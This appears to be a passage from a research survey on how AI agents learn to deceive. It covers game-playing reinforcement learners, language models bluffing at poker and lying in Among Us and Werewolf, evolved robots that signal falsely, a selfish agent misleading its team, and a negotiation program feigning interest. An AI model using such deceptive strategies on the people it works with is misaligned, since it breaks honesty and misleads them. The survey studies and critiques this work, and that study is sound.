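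In a second game, Alice had to make a detour to hide her goal. She needed a key to open the right door, and she could take either the key for that door or a more distant master key that opened both. Without the penalty, she took the shortest route, and Bob reached the door before her or at the same time in nearly every game. With the penalty, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time.

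Strouse and colleagues' penalty is closely related to Aitchison and colleagues' bonus. Suppose red has only one other option besides actions A and B. This action C has probabilities of 0.3 for red, 0.4 for green and 0.7 for blue, and its bonus is about 0.62. If red acts with the probabilities that the observer expects, its average bonus is

0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.62 ≈ −0.38

Against an observer who knows how red really behaves, red's average bonus is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between red's policy and the average policy over the roles. A divergence is never negative, so the average bonus is at most 0, which red gets by acting exactly like an average player who isn't red.

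Red can earn a positive average only if the observer's expectations are wrong. For example, if the observer still expects red to prefer action A, red earns 0.88 by taking action B. A learner that models its partner can identify such mistakes and account for what the observer has or hasn't seen. Strouse and colleagues' penalty does neither, but it doesn't rely on a correct model of the observer. If Alice's actions reveal no information about her goal, nobody can use them to guess it better than chance.

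*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction between privacy, which leaves an observer uncertain, and deception, which deliberately causes false beliefs. Under these definitions, Alice has learned privacy rather than deception.

### A reward for predicting beliefs

In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues rewarded agents for correctly predicting what others believe, with no bonus for making those beliefs false. In their game, a team of green agents and one red adversary move around two landmarks, and nobody is told at first which one is the target. The green agents get information about their combined distance from the target, while the adversary can only watch how they move. The green team scores well if one of its agents is close to the target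 and the adversary is far away.

Each agent's network includes a layer that represents its beliefs, such as which landmark is the target. In some versions, the agent also predicts the other agents' beliefs, and its reward falls as these predictions become less accurate. Calculating this reward during training requires the other agents' real beliefs, but the trained agents don't need them to play.

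| Version | Green team's score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| No belief layer | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Own beliefs only | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Green agents also predict others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary also predicts others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

The side that predicted the other agents' beliefs did better in both cases. Comparing the second row with the others shows the effect of adding this second-order prediction to agents that already represent their own beliefs.

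It is less clear that the green agents won by deceiving the adversary. For beliefs about two landmarks, the reward uses cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error that stays above zero if the other agent is unsure, even when the prediction is perfect. With perfect prediction, the cross-entropy is 0.69 if the adversary considers the landmarks equally likely, but only 0.33 if it is 90 per cent sure of one. The reward therefore favours making the other agent confident, whether it is right or wrong. Strouse and colleagues' penalty instead tends to favour an uncertain rival.

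Oguntola and colleagues report the scores but not how often the adversary chose the wrong landmark or held a false belief. Each green agent drifted towards a particular landmark, as it did without the reward, but in some games the agents swapped places. The higher score might come from misleading the adversary or from better coordination within the green team. The results come from one simple game, with five training runs for each version, and the researchers call them preliminary.

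### Letting the game decide what to reveal

Bayesian belief manipulation always rewards hiding the truth about a role, but the same kind of reward can favour honesty. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents for a game based on *Among Us*, in which crewmates try to identify an imposter. A crewmate earns a reward if its message makes the other surviving crewmates more confident about who the imposter really is.

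In many games, an agent needs to mislead some players while cooperating with others, as a spy in Avalon does with its opponents and the other spy. Sane and colleagues therefore let the game's rewards determine which beliefs are useful. Their method, Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS), trains a separate network to estimate how much reward will follow from a given combination of the observers' beliefs. It then calculates how a small change in the agent's policy would alter those beliefs over the next *k* steps and adjusts the policy towards beliefs with higher estimated reward.

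D-BOS can model the observer in two ways. The simpler version assumes that every observer sees what the agent sees, while the other uses a learned module to predict each observer's view separately. In both versions, the policy that plays the game takes only the agent's role and observation as inputs, so the partner model again influences the agent only through training.

Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with Bayesian belief manipulation and with ordinary reinforcement learning using only the game's rewards. Their version of Avalon has two spies and three resistance players, and the first side to win three missions wins. The table gives win rates with standard errors for red and the spies.

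| Training method | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game rewards only | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 |
| Bayesian belief manipulation | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.243 ± 0.098 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, learned observer views | not tested | 0.557 ± 0.048 |
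| D-BOS, 3 steps, learned observer views | not tested | 0.507 ± 0.012 |

The bonus for misleading others lowered the win rate in both games, whereas Aitchison and colleagues found that it raised red's score in Rescue the General. Neither result is firmly established. In Avalon, Sane and colleagues trained each method only three times. The runs with the bonus had win rates of 0.44, 0.15 and 0.14, and the first was higher than in any run trained on the game's rewards alone. In Rescue the General, red's performance eventually fell under every method as blue learned to win, so the comparison depends on when training stops.

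Sane and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes agents so cautious that observers can detect them, but they don't report measuring this. A simpler explanation is that hiding can conflict with winning. In Avalon, a spy can look innocent by never sabotaging a mission, but then the resistance will probably win. If the bonus is large enough to affect the agent's behaviour, the agent may earn more reward by hiding this way, even though it loses the game.

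### What happens without the observer model

The two versions of D-BOS provide the most direct test of the partner model. With one step of lookahead in Avalon, replacing the learned observer views with the agent's own view reduced the win rate from 0.557 to 0.363. With three steps, it fell from 0.507 to 0.423. All six runs with the learned views had a higher win rate than any of the three runs with only the game's rewards. This suggests that modelling what each observer can see helps, although the errors are large and the agent without the learned views still had a simple model of how observers update their beliefs.

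A detailed model can also mislead the agent that uses it. Sane and colleagues prove that if the predicted log-probabilities of actions are wrong by at most ε at each step, the estimate of an observer's beliefs after *k* steps is wrong by at most 2*k*ε. The error in the estimate is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities, so it can't exceed 2. If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 after one step and 1.0 after five.

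They use this to explain why five-step lookahead did badly in Rescue the General. The explanation is plausible because the players' views there are complicated images, but the theorem only puts an upper limit on the error and doesn't imply that performance will collapse. In Avalon, five-step lookahead did about as well as three-step.

The deceiver and its opponents learned together in these experiments, adapting to each other. Sane and colleagues leave open whether the agents could deceive players they had never met. In a third game, agents collect coins and a player's hidden role changes every episode. D-BOS gave little or no improvement there over the game's rewards alone. Observers had little time to form a belief about the role, and movements were the only signals.

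Zhang and colleagues studied a similar question by changing the prompts of language models. Players on the good side did better when prompted to state their beliefs about the other players and plan how to influence them. Their goal was for the group to discover the truth, so the result supports using explicit partner models for persuasion but doesn't show that these models help players deceive.

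## Language-model players that write down what their opponents believe

Some language-model players, such as Suspicion-Agent, keep their partner model as text. Before acting, the language model is prompted to write down its guesses about an opponent, and it then uses those guesses to plan.

### A poker player built from prompts

Guo and colleagues tested Suspicion-Agent mainly on Leduc Hold'em, a version of poker with only six cards, two of each of three ranks. Each player gets one private card and bets, then the dealer turns over a public card and the players bet again. A private card that matches the public card's rank wins. If neither matches, the higher card wins.

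One prompt turns the game program's numerical codes into sentences. GPT-4 then goes through four steps:

1. It reads the record of earlier games against this opponent, explains why it won or lost them, and describes the opponent's habits.
2. It uses these habits and the bets so far to put a probability on each card the opponent might hold.
3. It proposes several plans. For each plan and each possible card, it predicts the opponent's reply and estimates the chances of a win, a draw or a loss.
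4. It uses these estimates to choose its next action.

Guo and colleagues call this first-order modelling. Their second-order version adds two questions to the first step: when the opponent is likely to react to GPT-4's actions rather than go by its own cards, and what the opponent, which sees only GPT-4's bets, believes about how GPT-4 plays.

The value of a bluff depends on how likely the opponent is to fold. Suppose GPT-4 has a losing card and can bet 4 chips to win a pot of 2. It gains 2 chips if the opponent folds and loses 4 if the opponent calls, so the bluff is profitable on average only if the opponent folds more than two-thirds of the time.

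### Results against trained opponents

The researchers matched the agent against three programs that had learned the game by reinforcement learning (NFSP, DQN and DMC) and against CFR+, which approximates equilibrium play through counterfactual regret minimisation. Each match lasted 100 games, with 1 to 14 chips at stake per game.

| Opponent | Suspicion-Agent's chips | CFR+'s chips against the same opponent |
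|---|---|---|
| NFSP | +142 | +21 |
| DQN | +45 | +8 |
| DMC | +24 | +15 |
| CFR+ | −22 | – |

Guo and colleagues write that their agent, Suspicion-Agent, had the highest average winnings, about 25 per cent above CFR+'s. The two averages cover different opponents, because the CFR+ average includes 126 chips won from a version of Suspicion-Agent that ran on the older GPT-3.5. Against the three learned programs that both faced, Suspicion-Agent won 211 chips and CFR+ won 44. As in the corridor example, the equilibrium solver won less from weak opponents but did not lose to any opponent.

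The agent also bluffed when its opponents' play made bluffing worthwhile. It raised less often against NFSP and DQN, which never folded and so could not be bluffed, and more often against CFR+, which tended to fold weak hands.

Luck could explain much of the table. If 4 or 5 chips change hands in a typical game, chance shifts a 100-game total by 40 or 50, and only the win over NFSP is clearly larger than that. In another test, the players replayed the same 50 deals from both seats, so that neither had better cards overall. Suspicion-Agent won 47 chips from DMC in that test and lost 15 to CFR+.

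The agent also saw the opponent's card after every game, which poker players often don't. Without this information, its loss to CFR+ over 50 games from one seat grew from 16 chips to 45.

### Removing the opponent model

Guo and colleagues also ran the agent without its modelling prompts. This basic version still reviewed past games, but it treated all the opponent's actions as equally likely. Over 100 games against DMC, it lost 72 chips. The agent lost 26 with first-order modelling and won 24 with second-order modelling. Against CFR+, the basic version lost 89 chips, while the full agent lost 22.

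The basic version mostly checked and called, which put no pressure on opponents to fold. First-order modelling made the agent fold more often, which DMC could exploit by bluffing. Second-order modelling made it raise the most, including as a bluff after DMC's check suggested a weak hand.

The partner model therefore seems to have affected both deception and winning, but the evidence is limited. The 96-chip gap between the best and worst results against DMC is only about one and a half times the gap luck would typically produce between two such matches. The published action percentages count all raises together, so they don't show how many were bluffs.

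These results are now historical and depended heavily on the language model. With GPT-3.5, the same design lost 200 chips to DQN. *Readable Minds* (2026) studied whether newer language models start to model their opponents over many hands of Texas Hold'em. Deception based on a model of the opponent appeared only in agents with a memory of earlier hands (p < 0.001). This is partly by design, because an agent that forgets every hand cannot learn a particular opponent's habits over time.

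### Mostly evasive talk

Much of the recent work uses *Among Us*, in which crewmates carry out tasks while one or more imposters kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model. The players wrote a short memory and some reasoning before each action, but no prompt specifically asked what the others believed, so the study had no built-in partner model to remove.

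The researchers used another language model, Gemini, to sort the deceptive statements. It classed 91.2 per cent as equivocation, which they define as vague language that misleads while remaining technically true. For example, an imposter might say that it was near Storage but didn't really see what happened. Another 2.2 per cent were outright falsehoods, 0.7 per cent concealed relevant facts, and the rest could not be classified. Gemini's labels matched human judgements for 86 per cent of a sample of 50 statements.

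None of these kinds of deception predicted which side won. Imposters won most games, and their advantage grew with their number. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), and Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings and more talk, so a count of evasive statements would rise even if the players' behaviour stayed the same.

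It is also unclear how much of this vagueness was strategic. Equivocation was the most common label for both roles, even though crewmates have little reason to mislead anyone. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training for safety and helpfulness discourages outright lies but still rewards hedging.

Other studies find more deception but measure it differently. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) summarises WOLF, a Werewolf benchmark in which werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 per cent of their turns. WOLF uses the speakers' own reports of their honesty as the ground truth. The other players were only about 52 per cent accurate at judging who was deceiving.

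### Measuring whether an imposter changed anyone's mind

An imposter can win by hiding until time runs out, so a win doesn't show that it deceived anyone. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, measures beliefs directly. Before and after each discussion, every surviving player gives a probability that each of the others is an imposter. An imposter's deception score is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it:

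ΔS = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after)

The benchmark covers 21 language models and 8,718 games. Every model had a negative average score when it played against copies of itself, from −0.005 to −0.167. The crewmates suspected the imposters more after the discussion than before it.

When different models played each other, those with higher ratings as crewmates were better at identifying imposters (a correlation of 0.81). Ratings as an imposter correlated only weakly with the deception score (0.22) and more strongly with a measure that combines kills and survival (0.47). Mirakhor concludes that the imposters won by surviving and killing rather than by changing beliefs.

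The negative scores are weaker evidence of failed deception than they seem. Suppose a crewmate starts by giving each of four other players a 0.25 probability of being an imposter. After the discussion, it gives half of the players it judges a probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.1. If these estimates are accurate, four out of five real imposters are in the 0.4 group. The average suspicion of real imposters is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the score is 0.25 − 0.34 = −0.09.

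More generally, if crewmates' probabilities are accurate both before and after a discussion, and they forget nothing, their average suspicion of real imposters can't fall. The same limit applied to the bonus for hiding a role from an observer who knows how the role really behaves. Mirakhor found that the probabilities after discussion were accurate on average when different models played each other. A skilful imposter might therefore still get a negative score, but one closer to zero than if it had stayed silent or confessed. Sobel's definition compares the beliefs a message produces with those that other messages would have produced, whereas the score compares them only with beliefs before the meeting.

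The game program gave the imposters a lot of help with their lies. After a kill, it chose a room for the imposter's alibi, and before a meeting it offered three cover stories. It also rejected statements that gave the imposter away or that the speaker could not know to be true. With this check, 54.6 per cent of imposters' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8 per cent without it.

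This shows that knowledge of the map and the rules can produce more false signals, but it doesn't test a partner model. The imposters' structured memory records an alibi and a player to frame, but not what the crewmates believe about the imposter. The probabilities that players report are used to measure deception, and the imposters don't plan with them.

### Training crewmates to listen and speak

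In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the game program prompts each crewmate to say how it would vote, before the discussion and after every message. The answers don't affect the game, but the researchers use them to calculate the reward for helpful messages. They also train each crewmate to predict who the imposter is after every message.

The trained crewmates learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence. They won twice as often as those that learned by standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as untrained language models over four times their size.

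The crewmates explicitly model who the imposter might be, but not what the other crewmates believe. The training program gets those beliefs by querying them. The comparison with standard reinforcement learning shows that rewards based on beliefs can help honest players win, but the study focuses on the crewmates and doesn't test whether a partner model makes an imposter more deceptive.

### A partner model for detecting deception

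A written partner model can also help the mark. *AVCORP* presents a collection of 250 Avalon games, each with three good players and two evil ones. In every round, one of the good players, the Investigator, writes down:

- how the events so far would make sense if each other player were good, and if they were evil
- how strongly it suspects each player, on a five-step scale
- what each player believes
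- what each strongly suspected player wants the Investigator to believe, and why

The Investigator then makes a statement and names its suspects. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model from Alibaba, on examples of this reasoning. They tested it on 25 other games and counted a game as solved if, at the end, the model named both evil players and nobody else.

| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
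|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |
| Qwen3-8B, best trained version | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |

With only 25 games, the differences among the top few detectors could easily be due to chance. The best of the trained versions also comes from a single training run, and it learned to label the tactic behind each statement as well as the beliefs.

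The researchers then tested the models on 20 games between humans. Every trained version was better than the untrained model at identifying evil players round by round, but the results for final verdicts were less consistent. The version that did best on the synthetic games solved 7 of the 20, while the untrained model solved 4 with the same type of prompt and 8 with the other.

None of the main experiments removes only the belief entries from training, so they can't show how much those entries contribute. No opponent in the test games adapts to the detector. In the synthetic games, language models wrote the evil players' statements to fit assigned tactics, and quest outcomes were fixed in advance. The experiments measure how well the detector recognises deception, not whether this helps it win.

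### Does the written guess drive the action?

A language model can write a sensible guess about its opponent and then act for some other reason. Guo and colleagues' test without the modelling prompts doesn't rule this out, because the prompts may have improved play by making GPT-4 reason for longer or bet more aggressively, even if the content of its guesses made no difference. A more direct test would be to replace a guess with a false one and check whether the action changes accordingly.

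In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared players' beliefs with their actions in nine-player Werewolf. A program separate from the language model used game events to estimate the probability of each player's role. The researchers gave these estimates to the players as advice. Over 200 matched pairs of games, the good side won 39 per cent of games with the estimates and 20.5 per cent without them.

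Yet the players did what the estimates suggested only about 21 per cent of the time. A player choosing at random among five others would pick the suggested one 20 per cent of the time. The estimates also helped the good side more when only the werewolves received them than when only the good side did. If the players had used the information to their own advantage, the werewolves should have benefited instead.

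Gao and colleagues therefore don't attribute the higher win rate to the content of the beliefs. Their baseline may also have been at a disadvantage, because its prompt was designed around beliefs that were then removed. The researchers tried forcing players to use the estimates, but rejected this as unreliable. When the evidence hardly distinguishes between players, following the estimates can make decisions worse.

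*Confident at the moment of action* also describes MafiaScope, which asks a copy of each player for its beliefs after every public statement in the game Mafia. The copy's answers never enter the real game, so researchers can compare them with the player's later votes without influencing those votes. If a belief and a vote agree, the belief may have guided the vote, or both may have followed from the same conversation.

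*Lies We Can See* (2026) presents an agent that plays a version of *Among Us* in which players can deceive through movement as well as speech. Researchers can change five of the agent's components separately, including its memory and planning, which allows more controlled tests.

The belief a language model reports also depends on how the researcher asks for it. For 11 of his models, Mirakhor compared the probabilities they wrote with the probabilities they assigned to the words "yes" and "no" when asked whether a given player was the imposter. Both methods tended to identify the same main suspect, but across 78,838 pairs of estimates the correlation was only 0.34, and the written probabilities were usually more confident. A player's written estimate can therefore be a poor guide to how strongly it suspects someone, even when it correctly shows whom the player suspects most.

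## Deceptive signals that emerge without a partner model

Guo and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down what its opponent believed. Other researchers have given their agents no such instructions and no module for modelling a partner. They let robots and programs send signals, rewarded them for gaining food, territory or points, and found that some of the signals misled other agents.

### Robots that light up away from the food

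Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide. A food source and a poison source near opposite corners both gave off red light. A robot could tell them apart only at close range, by the colour of the paper under each. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison.

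Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The light itself carried no penalty, but a robot that drew others to the food then had to compete with them, because at most eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once.

The robot's controller was a very small neural network, with ten inputs connected directly to three outputs. Eight inputs gave the amounts of red and blue light in four directions, and the other two registered food and poison. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks. The third was a weighted sum of the inputs, and the robot's blue light came on when this sum was above 0. A strong negative weight from the food input was therefore enough to keep the light off while the robot was feeding. The controller had no memory except that the food and poison inputs faded gradually, to about a third of their strength after one second.

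The 30 weights started at random values and evolved over 500 generations in a population of 100 colonies. The researchers varied whether a colony consisted of ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and whether the parents of the next generation were the best 20 per cent of individuals or all the robots from the best 20 per cent of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared it with colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

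| | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Robots signal near food or near poison, and colonies find more food | Robots signal near food (12 runs) or near poison (8 runs), and colonies find more food |
| Unrelated robots | Robots signal away from food, and colonies find less food | Robots signal near food or near poison, and colonies find more food |

Honest signals took two forms. Some populations lit up near food and approached blue light, while others lit up near poison and mostly avoided blue light. Among clones selected by colony, populations that signalled near food averaged a score of 259.6, against 197.0 for those that signalled near poison. No population in this group switched systems once one was well established, because changing only the signal or only the response would have made communication fail.

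Deception evolved only among unrelated robots that competed as individuals. In all 20 runs, these robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 they were still attracted to blue light. Their colonies foraged significantly worse than colonies without working lights. This pattern fits evolutionary theory. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* explains that an individual's strategy depends on how well it survives and how well it helps its relatives. A robot that misleads its clones harms copies of its own genes, and one that misleads unrelated colony members harms itself if the whole colony is selected together.

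*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that a signal is useless or harmful without a suitable response, and a response is useless without a signal, so evolution can easily eliminate either one before the other appears. Floreano and colleagues suggest that in their experiments the response came first. Early robots flashed at random, but those that found food stayed there, so there was more blue light near food. Robots that approached the light found food sooner. Once most robots did so, a robot could draw competitors away from food by flashing elsewhere.

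### Why the robots kept giving some information away

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tested this explanation with unrelated robots that competed as individuals. In one experiment, they forced the robots to flash at random half the time. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly denser near the food than elsewhere, and after the ninth generation the robots were attracted to blue light.

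They also measured how much the blue light revealed about the direction of the food. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quadrants of its view by the amount of blue light and noted which one contained the food. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the proportions of time the food was in the brightest quadrant, the next brightest and so on, the information is

*I* = (ln 4 + Σ *p* ln *p*) / ln 4

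*I* is 0 if the light is unrelated to the food and 1 if it always indicates the food's direction exactly. For example, *I* is 0.12 if the brightest quadrant contains the food 52 per cent of the time and each of the others 16 per cent.

When the robots' use of the light could evolve, *I* rose to 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison or elsewhere. But *I* never fell to zero, and the robots were still slightly attracted to blue light at generation 500.

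Mitri and colleagues attribute the remaining flashes near food to the declining benefit of secrecy. When blue light is a good indicator of food, robots respond strongly to it, and a robot that lights up while feeding soon attracts others. As robots light up less near food, the light becomes a poorer indicator and the others respond less, so an occasional flash there does little harm. Selection then becomes too weak to remove the mutations that produce such flashes. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time.

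The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In each run, the researchers correlated the robots' attraction to blue light with the strength of selection against lighting up near food. The average correlation was only 0.13, though it was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another test, they cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value halfway through. Robots then lit up a third less often near food, as the explanation predicts. But they also foraged better and crowded more densely around the food, so the total information did not change significantly.

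This later result is closer to concealment than to deception. The robots remained attracted to blue light because it still carried some information about the food. The 2007 experiment is better evidence of deception because its colonies did worse with the lights than without them.

### A selfish agent on a team's channel

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that send each other lists of numbers whose meaning nobody decides in advance. Each agent sees only its surroundings on a grid. A neural network turns this view into a message, passes the message to agents within range, and combines the messages it receives to choose an action.

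The researchers first trained a team to maximise its total reward. They then replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward, and trained this agent while keeping the rest of the team fixed. It earned nothing for lying or for harming others. Its parameters changed in the direction

*g* = E[ Σ ∇ log π*ʲ*(*aʲ* | *z*) × *A* ]

where *A* is how much better the selfish agent did than expected, π*ʲ* is the policy of agent *j*, *aʲ* is that agent's action and *z* stands for all the agents' observations. The sum covers every agent, including the teammates, whose actions depend on the selfish agent's messages. If a teammate turns away from an unexplored area and the selfish agent then does well, training adjusts its messages to make that turn more likely.

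In the coverage tasks, six agents explore a grid and earn a point for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In the split version, only cells on the right side count. In the path-planning task, 16 agents each earn a point for every time step spent at their own goal, and no two agents can occupy the same cell. The table gives the average score per remaining team member and the score of the selfish agent.

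| Task | Selfish agent can't send messages | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | team 58.6, selfish 45.5 | team 45.6, selfish 103.7 | team 60.8, selfish 32.9 |
| Split coverage | team 47.5, selfish 27.6 | team 34.8, selfish 90.9 | team 50.8, selfish 10.4 |
| Path planning | team 28.0, selfish 17.8 | team 8.9, selfish 37.7 | team 27.1, selfish 5.6 |

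The selfish agent more than doubled its score in every task when it could send messages. In split coverage, the selfish agent and the five team members earned about 265 points in total whether or not it sent messages, so messaging only moved points from the team to the selfish agent. In path planning, the selfish agent gained about 20 points, while its 15 teammates lost about 287 in total.

To test whether the selfish agent's messages were false, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what those agents had seen. When they applied this decoder to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false goals and false maps of the cells the agent had visited. The teammates had learned to read the same code as the decoder, and when the researchers decoded the teammates' combined picture of the explored area, it was wrong too. The decoded messages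 alone would be weak evidence, because a decoder trained on other agents would also produce false output if the selfish agent used a private code.

The selfish agent misled the team only when it competed with them. When the researchers put it in a separate half of the grid, with its own cells to explore, sending messages made no difference to the scores. Wagner and Arkin's test for when deception can benefit the deceiver requires the same conflict of interest, but no program checked for one here.

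The team recovered nearly all its losses once it could continue training alongside the selfish agent. The selfish agent then earned less than it had when it couldn't send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok didn't train both sides together, leaving that for future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the selfish agent could have found new lies.

### Feigned interest in negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to bargain in English. Two players divide a collection of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole collection is worth 10 points to each player, but neither knows how the other values the items. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

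The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning. The copy bargained against this first network, which stayed fixed, and its reward was its score in the final deal.

In one reported example of deception, the program negotiated with a person over two hats, four books and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the program, and the other items were worth nothing to it. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused, claiming that the ball was worthless to them, although it was worth 2 points. The program then asked for only the hats and let the person have the rest, which gave it 10 points and the person 6. Because it had first demanded books it had no use for, it could present giving them up as a concession.

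Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this, but they don't count them or compare how often each version of the program did it. Asking for nearly everything is also an ordinary way to open a negotiation, and the program was trained on thousands of negotiations between humans. The misleading demand worked in this example, but that doesn't show that the program had learned to make such demands because they mislead.

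This program also had more of a partner model than the robots did. The imitator learned to predict both sides of a conversation. The strongest version generated ten possible messages, used these predictions to simulate five complete continuations of each, including the other player's replies, and sent the message with the highest average score. The imitator therefore counts as a partner model under Albrecht and Stone's broad definition. Nobody designed it to represent the partner's beliefs or item values, although its predictions may have depended on them.

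The simulated partner was too compliant. The strongest version reached a deal in 94.4 per cent of negotiations with the imitator but only 57.2 per cent of those with people, who often preferred no deal to giving in. Its average score was 8.3 against the imitator and 4.6 against people.

### How a signal can fit its mark without a model

In all these cases, training keeps a signal because of how others respond to it. Suppose a robot in the corridor game always hides on the left and sometimes drags mud to the centre by accident. Without mud, the seeker searches at random and the robot earns 3.3 on average. With mud, the seeker searches the centre 80 per cent of the time and each of the other corridors 10 per cent, so the robot earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Evolution or reinforcement learning will make the mud more common because it raises the robot's average payoff.

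The figure of 8 depends on seekers trusting tracks, but the robot never has to represent that trust. It only needs a stronger tendency to drag mud. Green's unrewarded deception in Rescue the General and the bluffs that poker programs find through self-play can arise the same way.

If seekers start avoiding the muddy corridor and split their searches between the other two, they find the robot half the time and its average score falls to 0. The robot then has to lose enough rounds for training to weaken the habit, whereas a robot with a partner model could change its signal without retraining.

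Finding a good signal this way also takes a great deal of experience. Each run by Floreano and colleagues involved 500,000 one-minute trials, which would take almost a year if run one after another. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained their selfish agent for 15 to 40 million time steps. Wagner and Arkin's hider needed no such training, but only because the researchers had supplied most of its knowledge.

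Blumenkamp and Prorok's method partly avoids guesswork by calculating how a change in a message would change the teammates' actions. It uses the teammates' actual networks, which are more accurate than any model of them could be. As with Aitchison and colleagues' discarded module, this information about the teammates is available only during training.

### Looking for a partner model inside a network

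A network may still develop a partner model that nobody designed. Floreano and colleagues' robots had almost no capacity for one, because their controllers had no hidden layer and almost no memory. A recurrent network carries internal values, called its hidden state, from one moment to the next, and it could use some of them to track its partner.

Researchers look for a partner model in a network by training a probe, a simple program that predicts a property of the partner from the network's internal values. If the probe works on new data, the network contains information about that property, but the probe alone can't show that the network uses it.

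*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) applied this method to *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare and serve soup together. The agent met partners that were fast or slow at each of the two jobs, and it could assign its partner a job. Its only goal was to make more soup, and nothing in its design or reward referred to modelling the partner.

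The probes did no better than chance at predicting the partner's speeds at the start of a game, but they improved as the agent gained experience with the partner. The agent tended to give partners the job they were faster at, and it reassigned the jobs when the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through. Probes did much worse on an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't tell them what to do.

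A third agent had trained with only one unchanging partner, so it had never needed to tell partners apart. Yet probes could predict a new partner's speeds better from this agent's hidden state than from that of the agent with no influence. A slow partner changes what an agent sees, and any memory of what it saw may reveal the partner's speed. Successful probing is therefore only weak evidence of a working partner model. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest also testing this by transplanting hidden states from one game to another, but they haven't done so. Their agents were also cooperative and tracked their partners' abilities rather than their beliefs.

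### Changing what the network represents

A stronger test is to alter the information inside a network and see whether its output changes accordingly. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beliefs in feedback* with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They connected two simple automata so that each one's output became the other's input, and trained a transformer to predict the sequence they produced. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each hidden state of each automaton and update it by Bayes' rule.

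Probes recovered these probabilities, explaining at least 99.2 per cent of their variation. The transformer represented the two automata in separate parts of its internal values, which takes fewer dimensions than representing every combination of their states. If each automaton has three hidden states and there are three possible signals, a joint representation needs up to 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 dimensions, while separate ones need 3 + 9 − 2 = 10.

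The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one automaton with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the one an ideal observer with the new belief would make. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. The network was therefore using these beliefs to make its predictions, although the method did not work for every pair of automata they tried. The transformer only predicted what would happen and had no incentive to mislead either automaton.

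Asking an agent what its partner believes is easier but less conclusive. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading AI models on household tasks in which agents have different information and can communicate only in limited ways. On the hardest tasks, the models correctly answered 45.0 per cent of direct questions about beliefs on average, but none completed a single task under the benchmark's strict measure of repeated success. Some failures may have had other causes, such as poor planning, but answering questions about beliefs correctly wasn't enough to complete the tasks.

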